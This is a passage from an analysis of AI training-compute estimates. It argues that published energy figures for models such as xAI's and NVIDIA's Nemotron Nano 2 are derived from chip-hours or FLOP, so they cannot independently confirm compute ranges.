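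Working backwards from the energy only recovers the 246 million hours it was calculated from. The assumed system power is 1,066 watts per GPU, or 1.52 times the GPU's rated power, so compute estimated from the same hours at any utilisation from about 15% to 100% would fall inside the chip-known range. A metered reading of 310 gigawatt-hours from xAI would be informative, because it would put the bottom of the range at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without one, the estimates would agree even if the true hours were a third of the estimated hours.

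Larger collections have the same weakness. Cottier and colleagues calculate energy costs for leading models from chip-hours, rated power and an assumed ratio of average to rated power. Morand and colleagues also use rated power, including in their estimate that GPT-4's servers used 27.4 gigawatt-hours. These figures are useful for studying costs and emissions, but adding them to the table would raise the hit rate without adding evidence that the ranges hold.

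Like Meta, NVIDIA has published both compute and energy figures. Its model card for the Nemotron Nano 2 family (NVIDIA, 2025) lists 1.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 708.3 megawatt-hours for pre-training a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 gives 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so NVIDIA evidently calculated the compute from the token count. If the chips were H100s and the energy figure excludes cooling, the run achieved 0.40 R, well inside the range.

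The energy figure is less convincing. The card calls it an estimate and gives 1.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 747.6 megawatt-hours for all stages together. Subtracting pre-training leaves about 8 × 10²² FLOP and 39.3 megawatt-hours for the other stages, which is the same FLOP per joule as in pre-training, within rounding. Olmo 3's later stages, by contrast, were mostly much less efficient than its pre-training. NVIDIA probably converted FLOP to energy at a fixed rate, in which case the two figures could not have disagreed.

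McCandlish's statement about Claude gives an upper bound on compute but no energy figure. A fair test needs a metered energy total for a large recent run and an independently counted compute figure for the same run.

Even the data needed for the hours-known range are scarce. Morand and colleagues examined 897 models in Epoch AI's database and found both the training time and the number of chips for only 131 of them, or 15%. Nine of those 131 lacked the chip's name. Training FLOP was available for about half the database, so developers and researchers have given figures for compute far more often than they have published the hours that would let others check those figures.
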